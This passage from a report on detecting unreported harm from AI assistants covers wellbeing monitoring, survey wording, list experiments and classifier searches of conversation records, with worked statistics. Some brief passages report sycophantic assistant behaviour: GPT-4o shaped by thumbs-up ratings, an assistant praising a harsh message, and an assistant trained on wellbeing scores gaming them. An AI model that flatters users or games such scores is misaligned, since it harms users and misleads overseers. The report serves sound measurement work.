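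Another weakness of the trials that van Oenen and colleagues reviewed is that they used the same questionnaire to guide treatment and to judge its success. Clients who discuss their scores every week may start to answer differently even if their lives stay the same. Van Oenen's team therefore planned a trial that would measure the outcome with a separate questionnaire.

Monitoring can still be useful for detecting harm even though its benefits for clients are small. A developer needs alerts to be accurate, whether or not they make anyone feel better. But de Jong's result suggests that companies may do little to help users if they collect scores without acting on them.

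### What a symptom score leaves out

Most monitoring questionnaires ask about symptoms. Låver, McAleavey and colleagues (2026), in *Deterioration in mental health*, interviewed 15 outpatients in Norway and found that, for them, getting worse also included trouble with work and relationships, physical pain, and hiding their condition from themselves and others. The constant effort to avoid a relapse exhausted some of them. One woman mowed her lawn only on days when she could face a chat with the neighbour. A questionnaire about her mood might show no change even as she did less and less.

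Some patients felt good at first as they got worse. They described feeling invigorated or euphoric while they overspent, overshared and lost touch with their own condition. A wellbeing questionnaire would record this as an improvement. The same could happen with users whose grandiose false beliefs grow during long chatbot conversations, so a sudden large rise in scores may deserve attention as well as a fall.

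Scores can also get worse for a good reason. Låver and colleagues cite research in which patients with poor scores at the end of therapy had become more aware of their problems. And patients found it hard to separate the effects of treatment from everything else in their lives, so it makes more sense to ask them how their lives are going than how the treatment has affected them.

### A version for assistants

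A developer could adapt this method for users who ask an assistant for personal advice. It would invite a random sample of them to answer a few questions each month and ask permission to link the answers to their conversations. The questions would cover sleep and mood, relationships with close family and friends, work or study, and everyday tasks, without mentioning the assistant. Monthly questions are better than questions after every conversation, which would burden heavy users and give them more weight in the results.

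With general questions, the developer doesn't have to guess every harm in advance. Before Curran and colleagues examined the evidence, a panel of therapists, researchers and service users listed 46 ways therapy could go wrong. Only 19 of the themes in the final model came from that list. An AI company's list of likely harms could easily be as incomplete.

The expected course would be harder to define than in therapy. Clients usually start therapy when they are unwell, so most should improve, whereas an assistant's users may start out well and stay well. For each user, the developer could take the expected course from the average later score of people who began with a similar score. This would also account for the tendency of unusually low scores to rise and unusually high scores to fall, regardless of what people do in between. Some of the comparison data should come from people who rarely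 or never use assistants for advice. Otherwise, harm that affected most users would become part of the expected course, as it could in therapy.

Suppose the woman with the sister joins such a study shortly before the quarrel and scores 30 out of 40. People who start at 30 average 29.5 a month later, and their scores vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 4. The developer sets the threshold so that 5% of the comparison group fall below it:

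threshold = 29.5 − 1.645 × 4 ≈ 22.9

The woman scores 21, mainly because of her answers about family. Her score triggers an alert, even though she still thinks the message was her own mistake. A member of the study team contacts her and asks what happened. With her permission, reviewers read the conversation and judge whether a more careful answer would probably have changed the outcome.

Most alerts would have nothing to do with the assistant. Take the earlier example of 10,000 users who asked for relationship advice, 200 of whom were harmed. Suppose half of the harmed users fall below the threshold, along with 5% of the others:

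| | Users | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed by the advice | 200 | 100 |
| Not harmed by it | 9,800 | 490 |
| Total | 10,000 | 590 |

Only 17% of the alerts are correct, but the reviewers find 100 of the 200 harmed users by investigating 590 cases instead of 10,000. At the invented detection rate of 0.075% for complaints, the same 200 people would probably not produce even one recognised report.

If each month's result were independent of the last, about a quarter of unharmed users would trigger at least one false alert within six months. To reduce these, the developer could require two low scores in a row before contacting anyone about the assistant, but it should immediately offer help to any user who reports severe distress.

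The total number of alerts is also informative, because a comparison group of 10,000 people would produce about 500, and an excess of 90 is unlikely to be chance. But people who ask for relationship advice are often already quarrelling, which could lower their scores whatever the assistant said. The comparison group should therefore include people with similar troubles who didn't ask an assistant about them. Even then, only a randomised trial could establish the cause with much confidence.

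Wellbeing questions are better at detecting some of the five harms scored earlier than others. They could detect a broken relationship or an employee in trouble over an unchecked error. They are unlikely to detect a false belief about pensions or a fading ability to write letters, because neither necessarily makes anyone unhappy. Users who depend on the assistant may also score well as long as it remains available.

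### Dropout and intrusion

People who are doing badly may stop answering questionnaires. One patient Låver and colleagues interviewed said that her questionnaires showed she was getting better. Later in the interview, she admitted that she skipped them when she felt particularly bad because she was afraid of what her answers might reveal. Another patient, however, found it easier to be honest on the questionnaire than in conversation.

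Missing answers can badly distort the results. Suppose 600 of 10,000 users get worse, and half of them stop answering, compared with 10% of everyone else. Of the 8,760 users who still answer, 300, or 3.4%, will have got worse, when the true figure is 6%. The estimate would be 3% if the developer assumed that none of the missing users had got worse, and 15.4% if it assumed that all of them had. The developer should publish this range and phone a random sample of those who stopped answering, which would narrow the range considerably. It should also email the questions, because users who have had a bad experience may have stopped opening the app.

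People also tire of answering the same questions. A patient at the Dutch clinic had seen the standard questionnaires so often that "you can dream them", and said they were easy to click away. She preferred the interview, which forced her to think. Interviewing every user each month would be far too expensive, but a developer could keep the questionnaire very short and interview a small random group.

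The questions are also intrusive. Someone who uses an assistant for recipes and the occasional family problem doesn't expect its maker to ask about their sleep and their marriage. Participation should be voluntary, with a plain explanation of who will read the answers, and users should be able to withdraw without losing any features. People who are ashamed of what happened may be the most likely to refuse. Having a separate research team ask the questions might reassure some of them.

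A separate team would also protect the results from the company's influence. Rozental and colleagues found that therapists may resist monitoring because managers could use the scores to compare them or blame them for poor results. Product teams have similar reasons to prefer a measure that makes their assistant look good. The developer should also keep the scores out of the assistant's training, or it could repeat OpenAI's mistake with thumbs-up ratings and GPT-4o. An assistant trained to raise wellbeing scores might learn to make people feel better on the day they fill in the questionnaire.

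## Writing survey questions that do not depend on blame

Questions about wellbeing can reveal that a user is doing badly, but not what happened. A developer can instead ask about particular events, and the wording determines whether the answers reveal harm to people who blame themselves. An event question is about whether something happened, regardless of the cause ("In the past 30 days, has a relative or friend stopped speaking to you?"). An attribution question is about what or who caused it ("Has an AI assistant damaged one of your relationships?"). A user whose sister stopped speaking to her, and who blames herself for it, would answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

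Event questions should therefore come before attribution questions, as they did in the German therapy survey. Once a question mentions AI assistants, respondents know what the survey is about and may leave out anything they consider their own fault.

### Open questions and checklists

Bent, Padula and Avins (2006), in *Better Ways to Question Patients about Adverse Medical Events*, randomly assigned 214 men to one of two open questions or to a checklist. The men reported 11 and 14 adverse events in response to the open questions, and 238 on the checklist. If the groups were about the same size, that is more than three events per man with the checklist, and one for every five to seven men with the open questions.

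Every man was taking a placebo, so no drug caused any of the 238 events. A man who reads a long list of complaints will remember the headache and the bad night's sleep he would have had anyway, and he may also feel worse because he expects side effects. A checklist records these complaints along with any real reactions to a drug, and only a comparison group can separate them. If an equally large group on a real drug had ticked 300 items, the drug would account for only about 62 of them.

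*Questioning clinical trial participants about their health* (Allen, Chandler and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 33 studies that compared ways of asking, mostly in drug research. Participants generally reported more events when the questions were more specific. Where the reviewers could calculate a ratio, the share of participants who reported at least one event in answer to an open question was 0.12 to 0.64 times the share with a checklist. So if half of a group reported an event on a checklist, 6% to 32% would report one in answer to an open question.

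In six of the studies, people tended to mention the more severe or bothersome events in answer to an open question, and some of the milder ones only when asked specifically. But in two other studies, people mentioned some quite severe events only in an interview. The reviewers suggest that the methods may work best together. Asking an open question first also lets people describe harms that are not on the list.

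The review couldn't establish whether checklists make it easier to detect a difference between a drug and a placebo. People report more reactions when given a checklist, but the extra reports include complaints they would have had anyway, which can hide a small difference. A developer should keep its checklist short and specific, and leave out everyday annoyances such as feeling tired.

### Starting from the event instead of the cause

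The survey of 2,582 hospital patients mentioned earlier used both approaches on the same people. Interviewers telephoned patients about nine months after they left hospital, according to *Using Cognitive Probes in a Telephone Survey* (Clarridge, Weissman and colleagues, 2010). They first asked about four possible causes: changes to usual medicines, new medicines, surgery and tests. One question was "Did you have any complications as a result of your surgery?" They then asked about 11 symptoms and conditions, such as infection, nerve damage and falls, regardless of cause. Finally, they asked whether the patient had needed to return to a hospital because of complications.

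After physicians removed duplicates and doubtful cases, 540 adverse events remained from the questions about causes, 300 more from the questions about symptoms, and 5 more from the last question. About three-quarters of the 305 events from the later questions came from the four causes that the interviewers had already asked about. The clearest example is surgery, with 141 events from the direct question and 151 more from the later ones, including 49 cases of nerve damage that patients hadn't mentioned when asked about complications of surgery.

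They may not have thought of it as a complication, or they may have remembered more the second time. Clarridge and colleagues always asked the questions in the same order, so they can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of having another chance to answer. Their survey also doesn't show that event questions should come first, since theirs came second. The reason to put them first in a survey about assistants is that an early question about assistants could influence every later answer.

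Patients' answers also compare reasonably well with medical records. In a 2008 study by Weissman and colleagues, physicians used parallel methods to look for adverse events in interviews with 998 patients and in the same patients' records. They found at least one event for 23% of patients in the interviews and 11% in the records. The interviews also revealed 21 serious, preventable events missing from the records, 9 of which happened after discharge. Agreement between the two sources was poor, so neither was complete. According to PSNet's *Comparing patient-reported hospital adverse events with medical record review* (2010), a summary of the study, the researchers saw no sign that patients were confusing poor service with harm, and suggested adding event questions to satisfaction surveys. A developer that already surveys its users could add similar questions at little cost.

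The choice of term matters too. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) advises against asking patients whether they have experienced a "medical error", a term that only about half of Americans feel they understand. Even if the survey defines it, patients still have to decide whether a clinician's mistake caused what happened. When researchers asked hospital patients about "feeling unsafe" instead, the number of reported safety events roughly doubled. But AHRQ points out that people who distrust doctors may never feel safe. A question about feeling unsafe with an assistant would pick up people who are uneasy about AI and miss the woman with the sister, who felt comfortable with the draft when she sent it.

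### Victims who don't use the word

Researchers on sexual violence have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Many women whose experience meets the definition of rape call it something else, such as "miscommunication" or "bad sex". Surveys therefore ask first whether specific acts have happened, and only afterwards whether the respondent would call the experience rape. Wilson and Miller (2016), in *Meta-Analysis of the Prevalence of Unacknowledged Rape*, combined 28 such studies, covering 5,917 women whose answers met that definition. On average, 60.4% didn't call their experience rape.

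A survey that asked only "Have you ever been raped?" would have missed all of these women. The share it would have missed varied from 27.6% to 88.2% between samples, so no standard correction could fix the results. The analysis doesn't show how many of the women blamed themselves. Some may have, while others may have been reluctant to use the word about somebody they knew. Wilson and Miller recommend wording that describes behaviour and avoids labels, which works in either case.

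Fraud is closer to bad advice from an assistant, because the victim usually takes the final step of handing over the money. Beals (2014), in *The Impact of Survey Context on Self-Reported Rates of Fraud Victimization*, cites studies of known fraud victims. For certain types of fraud, as many as 70% didn't identify themselves as victims when asked. Surveying known victims shows how many cases a question misses, and a developer could test its own questionnaire this way by including some users who had already expressed regret in a conversation.

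Beals also tested whether a survey's title and opening questions affect the answers. She randomly assigned 3,000 American adults to one of three versions of an online survey with identical questions about fraud. One version was titled "Crime and Fraud in the United States" and began with six questions about crimes such as robbery and assault. Another was about consumer buying, and the third was neutral. In the crime version, 24% reported a successful fraud in the past year, compared with 28% in the neutral version and 27% in the consumer version. For investment fraud, the figure was 8% in the crime version and 14% in the neutral one.

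The effect was much larger among people who placed themselves high on the social ladder. An estimated 23% of them reported fraud in the crime version and 39% in the neutral one. Beals suggests that the questions about robbery made people think only of the most serious frauds. She didn't measure shame, so the experiment can't show whether pride played a part. Among Black respondents, the crime version increased reporting. Beals warns that a higher figure isn't necessarily more accurate. The experiment still gives developers a good reason to avoid the title "Survey of harm from AI", which could make people think only of disasters.

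All three versions asked people whether somebody had "defrauded" them, which still requires a judgement about who was at fault. DeLiema and colleagues (2018) went further by not asking people to identify themselves as fraud victims, partly because of earlier findings about crime surveys. They asked 1,268 people aged 50 or over in the Health and Retirement Study, a large American survey, about investment fraud, prize and lottery fraud, and misuse of accounts. For prize and lottery fraud, a question about the event might be "Have you paid a fee to collect a prize that never arrived?", which people can answer yes to even if they think they were simply greedy.

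### How far the wording moves the answer

Meditation surveys show how much a harm rate can depend on the question. Meditation is like using an assistant in that people often do it alone with an app, mostly like it, and could easily think that a bad experience means they did it wrong. People in four samples answered both a general question about distressing or difficult experiences and a checklist. *Prevalence of meditation-related adverse effects in a population-based sample* (Goldberg, Lam and colleagues, 2021) and *Incidence and Predictors of Meditation-Related Unusual Experiences and Adverse Effects* (Van Dam, Targett and colleagues, 2025) each report on one sample. *Prevalence and Predictors of Self-Reported Adverse Experiences in Digital Meditation Training* (Beloborodova, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports on the other two, which come from trials of a meditation app.

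| Sample | People | At least one item on a checklist | General question | Impaired functioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg and colleagues | 434 | 50.0% | 32.3% | 10.6% |
| Van Dam and colleagues | 886 | 78.3% | 31.4% | 9.1% |
| Beloborodova and colleagues, students | 315 | 65.4% | 27.9% | 6.7% |
| Beloborodova and colleagues, adults | 396 | 41.9% | 10.1% | 3.0% |

A researcher could honestly report that either 9% or 78% of the 886 people Van Dam's team studied had a bad experience with meditation, depending on the measure. The team's second checklist gave 58.4%. The Association for Psychological Science's *Does Meditation Come With Side Effects?* explains that people don't always know whether an experience counts as adverse, so they may not mention it unless a checklist does.

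Answers are more stable when the wording stays the same. *Unpleasant meditation-related experiences in regular meditators* (Schlosser, Sparby and colleagues, 2019) reports that 25.6% of 1,232 people said yes when asked whether they had ever had "particularly unpleasant experiences" that they thought meditation may have caused. In *Prevalence, predictors and types of unpleasant and adverse effects of meditation* (Pauly, Bergmann and colleagues, 2021), 22% of 1,370 people said yes to nearly the same question, and 13% had experiences that they rated as at least moderately distressing. A developer that wants to compare versions of an assistant should therefore keep its questions and severity threshold fixed.

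Questions that use the word "harm" produce the lowest figures. Goldberg and colleagues describe research on two mindfulness courses in which 67% to 73% of participants reported unpleasant experiences, but only 2% to 7% reported harm. The researchers defined harm as being worse off than "you would have been if you hadn't done the course". This is close to this report's definition, but it makes a poor survey question because participants aren't in a position to judge it.

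Another weakness of most of these questions is that they ask about the event and its cause together. The checklist that Beloborodova's team used, for example, asks whether each experience happened "as a result of meditation". The gap between the checklist and the general question therefore shows the benefit of listing specific experiences, but not of leaving out the cause. *Defining and Measuring Meditation-Related Adverse Effects in Mindfulness-Based Programs* (Britton, Lindahl and colleagues, 2021) gives a better model. For each of 44 experiences, an independent interviewer asked whether it had occurred, whether meditation had caused it, how long it lasted, whether it was pleasant or unpleasant, and how it affected daily life.

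The question about pleasantness is worth copying. In Beloborodova and colleagues' adult sample, 166 people ticked at least one item on the checklist of adverse experiences, and 93 of them rated at least one of these experiences as neutral or positive. A question about overall satisfaction would have detected almost nothing, because among the students, 89.8% of those who reported a difficult experience were glad to have practised meditation, compared with 91.6% of the others.

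The adult sample also shows that people can blame the wrong thing. Of the 396 participants, 47 had used the app's lessons but done no guided meditation, or only a five-minute introduction. They reported distressing experiences at about the same rate as the others. Forty-seven self-selected people are too few to rule out a difference of ten percentage points, so Beloborodova and colleagues go too far in concluding that meditation didn't cause these experiences. The comparison still shows that an attribution question can overcount harm as well as undercount it, and that even a checklist of events needs a comparison group.

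### Events people are ashamed of

Some users know what happened and would rather not say. Survey researchers have indirect methods for this, and the best known is the list experiment. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. The first group sees four harmless statements, such as "I cooked for friends" and "I missed a train", and each person says how many are true, without saying which. The second group sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I lost money because I didn't check something." If the first group averages 1.80 and the second 1.90, about 10% of people have lost money this way.

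Nobody reveals their own answer, unless all five statements are true of them or none are. The disadvantage is that the harmless statements add a lot of random variation. Suppose 10,000 people take part, half in each group, and the counts have a standard deviation of 1:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(1 ÷ 5,000 + 1 ÷ 5,000) ≈ 3.9 percentage points

If all 10,000 had answered a direct question and 10% had said yes, the margin of error would have been about 0.6 percentage points. A list experiment would need roughly 44 times as many people to match that precision.

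Randomised response loses less precision. Each person privately tosses a coin, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if tails. If 55% say yes, the coin accounts for 50 points and the other 5 come from the half who answered truthfully, so the estimate is again 10%. With 10,000 people, the margin of error is about 2 points. However, some respondents find the procedure odd, and people may dislike having to say yes to something they didn't do.

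Both methods help when people are embarrassed, but not when they sincerely blame themselves. The woman with the sister would leave "An AI assistant harmed me" out of her count however well the method protected her, so the sensitive statement has to describe an event. Reviewers also can't use indirect answers to find a conversation, because nobody knows who had the experience. A developer could use a list experiment once, on a large sample, to check whether people are hiding an event. If the direct question gave 3% and the list gave 10%, the developer would have good reason to make the direct question more private, for example by moving it from a telephone interview to an online form.

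### A questionnaire for users of assistants

These ten questions are for the harms that people can notice. An outside research organisation should send them under a neutral title, such as "Your past month", and people should answer in private. The questions cover the past 30 days unless otherwise stated.

1. How has the past month gone for you? Please mention anything that went badly.
2. Did any of these happen to you?
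   - A relative, partner or friend stopped speaking to me, or I stopped speaking to them.
   - I sent a message that I later wished I hadn't sent.
   - I lost money on something I bought, signed or agreed to.
   - Somebody found a serious mistake in work I had handed in.
   - I put off seeing a doctor, or changed a treatment, and my health got worse.
   - My home had a power cut that lasted more than an hour.
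3. For each one you ticked, on about what date did it happen? Had the problem behind it started before this month?
4. How much has it affected your daily life, and is it still affecting you?
5. Before it happened, did you get information, advice or help with writing from any of these: a friend or relative, a professional, a search engine, an online forum, an AI assistant, or none of them?
6. What did you do with that help? Did you use it as it was, change it, or ignore it?
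7. What do you think led to what happened? Tick all that apply: something I did, something another person did, information or advice I received, bad luck, don't know.
8. If you used an AI assistant, did it make things better, make them worse, or make no difference?
9. Did you tell anyone about the assistant's part in this, for example with a thumbs-down, a complaint or a public post?
10. May a researcher look at how often you used the assistant and read the conversations connected with what you have described?

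The woman would tick the first two events in question 2. She would say that she had used an AI assistant and sent its message unchanged. She would tick "something I did" for question 7 and probably choose "no difference" for question 8. A survey with only question 8 would record her as unharmed. With the full questionnaire and her permission, a reviewer can read the conversation and see that the assistant praised the tone of a harsh message.

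Question 7 accepts several answers because people can blame themselves and the assistant at once. A developer could use questions 7 and 9 to compare how often people complain when they blame themselves and when they don't.

The recall period is short because people forget. AHRQ describes a 2017 survey in which 9% of people reported a medical error in the past year that affected them or someone they knew. Only another 14% reported one from the four years before that, less than half of what a steady rate would produce. People also misremember older events as falling within the period a question covers, so question 3 asks for a date. A month is too short for harms that emerge slowly, so the developer should repeat the survey with the same people. *The Effectiveness and Exploratory Cost-Effectiveness of Regular Meditation* (Ofori Ward, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to do this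 with 600 beginners, asking about adverse effects every month for a year.

The sample must include people who have stopped using the assistant. Goldberg and colleagues criticise earlier meditation surveys for recruiting mostly current meditators, since people who had a bad experience may have stopped meditating. AHRQ cites research suggesting that up to half of patients and families change providers after an adverse event. The developer should therefore draw the sample from everyone who used the assistant in the past six months.

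For comparison, the developer should ask the same questions of light users who resemble the heavy users in age, sex, country, work and family situation. It should classify people by how much they used the assistant in the month before the recall period. Otherwise someone who turned to the assistant because of a quarrel would count as a heavy user, and the quarrel would look like a result of heavy use.

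### Reading the result

Suppose 5,000 heavy users and 5,000 similar light users answer the survey, and 18% of heavy users (900 people) report one of the five harmful events, compared with 12% of light users (600 people). Suppose also that only 2% of heavy users (100 people) say that the assistant made things worse.

An attribution question alone would give a harm rate of 2%. The event questions show a gap of 6 percentage points between the two groups, or 300 people, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points. If the groups would have fared equally well with equally light use, the extra use accounts for 300 of the 900 cases. At most a third of the people harmed would then blame the assistant, and probably fewer, because some of the 100 who blame it will be mistaken.

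The gap doesn't show which 300 people came to harm. It is also a net figure, and would still be 6 points if the assistant had led to an event for 9% of heavy users and prevented one for 3%. Because light users also use the assistant, the comparison leaves out any harm that light use is enough to cause.

Confounding could produce the whole gap. This happens when heavy users differ from light users in some other way that affects the outcome. Suppose that 30% of people who begin the month in a serious dispute report an event, compared with 10% of everyone else, and that the assistant makes no difference to either group. If people in disputes use assistants more, the result could look like this:

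| | In a dispute at the start | Events among them | Events among the others | All events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 40% | 40% × 30% = 12% | 60% × 10% = 6% | 18% |
| Light users | 10% | 10% × 30% = 3% | 90% × 10% = 9% | 12% |

The groups could match on age, sex and work and still differ in this way. The second part of question 3 helps because it lets the developer look separately at problems that began during the month. It would be better to ask everyone about disputes a month earlier and then compare heavy and light users who gave the same answer. Even then, heavy users may differ in ways that nobody thought to ask about.

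Nonresponse can also create or hide a gap between heavy and light users. Suppose the true rate is 12% in both groups, but 80% of heavy users who had an event answer the survey, compared with 50% of everyone else. The survey would then show about 18% for heavy users and 12% for light users. This could happen if the invitation mentioned AI and heavy users with a grievance were keen to reply. If ashamed users stayed away instead, the survey would understate the harm. Nonrespondents can differ in other ways too. Fowler, Epstein and colleagues (2008), in *Adverse events during hospitalization*, thought their estimate for hospital patients was probably too low because many older patients hadn't responded. A developer can phone some of the people who didn't reply, as with the monthly wellbeing questions, and can also compare how much respondents and nonrespondents used the assistant.

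Finally, heavy users who guess that the survey is about AI may search their memories harder, or tick more boxes because they expect the researchers to be looking for problems. Question 2 includes a power cut to detect this, since an assistant can't cause one. If 6% of both groups report a power cut, heavy users probably aren't just more inclined to tick boxes. But if 9% of heavy users and 6% of light users report one, the ratio is 1.5, the same as for the harmful events, and the developer should suspect that the way people answered explains much of the gap in harmful events.

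## Searching conversation records for harm nobody reported

Surveys reach only the people who answer them, but a developer also has records of what users typed, and people tell assistants things they tell nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Searching these records can find harmed users who never complained and don't blame the assistant, provided the harm left a trace in the text.

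### The procedure

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people regret acting on an assistant's advice about a relationship.

1. Define the harm in writing. Record separately whether the user acted on the advice, whether something then went badly, and whom the user blames, so that someone who writes "my own fault" still counts.
2. Draw a random sample of conversations, including those that ended with thanks.
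3. Have a cheap AI model discard irrelevant conversations and a stronger one classify the rest.
4. Have people classify some of the same conversations, both flagged and unflagged, without seeing the model's answers.
5. Group similar flagged conversations and read a description of each group.
6. Estimate how common the harm is, correcting for the classifier's errors.
7. Decide what to do, using a rule written before the results came in. For example, the developer might test a change to the assistant if regret is twice as common as under the previous version.

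Sharma and colleagues followed most of these steps in their study of Claude, but they had trouble checking their classifiers. Their screening model passed 110,233 of about 1.5 million conversations to the stronger model. In a separate test, it discarded about 12% of the conversations that the stronger model graded moderate or severe, so the published rates are probably a little low for that reason alone. One person graded 50 conversations on seven scales, and the stronger model exactly matched 74% of those 350 grades.

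The check on signs of actual harm, such as regret, was much less thorough. The researchers had only a handful of real examples, and they revised the model's instructions until its answers matched their own. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many more detections. That limits how high the false alarm rate could be, but half of the roughly 270 conversations flagged for actualised action distortion could still be mistakes.

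One classifier looked for users who treated Claude as an authority. Grouping the conversations it flagged showed that one of the largest groups consisted of users doing the opposite, for instance by making Claude call them "Master". A total count of flagged conversations would have hidden this error.

### How Clio groups conversations

Sharma and colleagues did the grouping using the method from Clio, a system Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted done. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers, giving similar numbers to answers with similar meanings, and groups answers whose numbers are close. A model then writes a title and summary for each group, and analysts browse these on a map.

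Four measures protect users' privacy. The model leaves private details out of both its answer about each conversation and its summary of each group. The system drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. Finally, a model reads the summaries and removes any that still contain private information, including anything that could identify a village of 100 people.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew, and it assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final groups. These results are encouraging, but they come from the company's own tests, and the method offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), by outside researchers, is about extracting private information from Clio-style summaries.

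Clio can find patterns that nobody defined in advance. It revealed a network of accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic, although no single conversation broke the rules. Anthropic also ran it after Claude gained the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, because staff knew they couldn't predict every problem. The published successes mostly concern users who misuse Claude, but the same approach could work for users who come to harm. An analyst could select conversations in which people return to a personal problem, then have Clio group them by what has happened since those people last sought advice. A group titled "sent the drafted message and got no reply" might then appear even if nobody had thought to look for it.

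As with ratings and reviews, a search of conversation records should include happy users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that one of the first signs of trouble at OpenAI was a batch of emails its leaders received in March 2025 from people who were having "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT and felt that it understood them as nobody else had.

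Rare harms can disappear when conversations are grouped. At the rate Sharma and colleagues found, a random 100,000 conversations would contain about 18 with a sign of actualised action distortion. *CLIOPATRA* gives 50 conversations as an example minimum group size, so an analyst would never see those 18. The developer therefore has to select a broad but relevant set first, such as all conversations about family quarrels. The analysis is affordable, since Tamkin and colleagues put the price of a run on 100,000 conversations at $48.81.

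When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. A developer that wanted to follow up with harmed users would need similar access, and would lose much of the privacy protection that makes Clio attractive.

### Signs that users blame themselves

People who blame themselves may never criticise the assistant, so a classifier has to detect other signs of harm. The examples in this table are invented.

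| Sign | Example | How well tested | Common false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret after acting on advice | "I should never have sent it" | A handful of real cases | Regret about something unrelated |
| Repeated repair attempts | Rewording one question three times | Studied as feedback, not as harm | Ordinary refining |
| Apology for asking badly | "Sorry, I explained that badly" | Proposal only | Politeness |
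| Returning with a worse problem | "Now she's blocked me" | Proposal only | The problem would have got worse anyway |
| Abrupt exit or change of subject | Dropping the quarrel to ask for a recipe | Proposed as a sign of dissatisfaction | The user has what they need |

None of this research validated a classifier for self-blame itself. The work on repair attempts suggests that a single correction is weak evidence of harm. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. More than half of the messages in later turns contained some feedback on the assistant's answers.

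Even ordinary dissatisfaction is hard to recognise from what people type. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested models on messages whose writers had reported whether they were dissatisfied. In English, 17.8% of the messages were labelled as dissatisfied. Models were scored on roughly the share of their flags that were correct, averaged over all possible thresholds, so random guessing would score 17.8%. The models beat that by up to 15 percentage points, so even with the best result, about two flags in three would be wrong on average. Comparing each message with the same user's previous one seemed to help. This could suit self-blame, because an apology is more telling from someone who doesn't normally apologise.

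*TRACE* (2026) proposes a way to combine signs of dissatisfaction with AI agents. The system multiplies its confidence in each sign by a weight of 1, 0.8 or 0.5, and investigates the conversation if the highest result reaches 0.7. Signs with a weight of 0.5 can therefore never trigger an investigation, even when several appear together. This rule would work poorly for self-blame, because an apology, a reworded question and a return the next day are stronger evidence together than separately. *TRACE* also gives full weight to an abrupt exit, even though many users leave because they have their answer.

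### What developers have estimated

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives estimates for three kinds of distress. The last column applies them to the 800 million weekly users mentioned earlier.

| Possible sign of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
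| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The message figure for suicide also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Some users show more than one sign, so the rows can't be added together.

The figures describe users' condition but don't show how ChatGPT affected it. Many people with suicidal thoughts had them before they opened the app. The attachment figure comes closest to measuring harm from the assistant, because it covers attachment at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Clinicians who judged whether ChatGPT's replies in these conversations were desirable agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

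The nearest equivalent for Claude comes from Sharma and colleagues (2026), who found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one conversation in 300. That looks higher than OpenAI's figures, but the definition is broader and the unit is different. Someone who discusses a crisis in 20 conversations in one week counts once in OpenAI's user figures and could count 20 times in Anthropic's.

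OpenAI warned that its later measurements might not be comparable with those of 2025, so a fall in the numbers could result from a new definition. The company's detection work has also stayed narrow. In 2026, OpenAI said that its work on risks that become clear only over time focused on self-harm and harm to others. In October, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) noted that OpenAI had released its first report on teenagers' use. As the headline implies, the number of alerts parents receive is a poor guide to how many teenagers are in danger. None of these estimates includes people who followed bad advice and blamed themselves.

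### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a developer uses a classifier to search one million conversations, of which 0.1% are harmful. The classifier detects 80% of the harmful ones and has a specificity of 99%, meaning it leaves 99% of the harmless ones unflagged.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,790 | 989,210 | 1,000,000 |

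Only 7.4% of the alarms are correct, and a developer that reported the share of flagged conversations as the rate of harm would give 1.079%, more than ten times the true figure. OpenAI makes the same point about its own estimates, comparing them to a test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If the developer knows the classifier's error rates, it can correct the estimate:

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate) = (1.079% − 1%) ÷ (80% − 1%) = 0.1%

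The formula is exact, but small errors in its inputs can make the answer badly wrong. If the false alarm rate was 1% but the developer believed it was 0.9%, it would calculate a true rate of 0.23%. If it believed the false alarm rate was 1.1%, the answer would be negative. To measure the false alarm rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to read about 38,000 harmless conversations. The 50 conversations in Sharma and colleagues' human check are far too few for that, although they were a reasonable test of whether the model understood the scales.

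Reading only the flagged conversations takes less work. If reviewers read a random 1,000 of the 10,790 and confirm harm in 74, the developer can estimate that its classifier found about 800 harmful conversations, with a margin of error of roughly 175. The 200 that it missed are much harder to count. A random 1,000 unflagged conversations would probably include none of them, and even if reviewers found none, there could still be almost 3,000 missed cases. The developer should therefore report the 800 as a minimum and have reviewers read extra conversations that the classifier nearly flagged.

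A second model can remove many false alarms if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it confirms 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms. That leaves 720 real cases and about 100 false alarms, so 88% of the remaining alarms are correct. But if half of the false alarms fool both models, more than 5,000 remain, and only one alarm in eight is correct. The risk of shared mistakes is a good reason to use a judge from a different family of models and to have people check its judgments. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of them Google staff, support both in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*.

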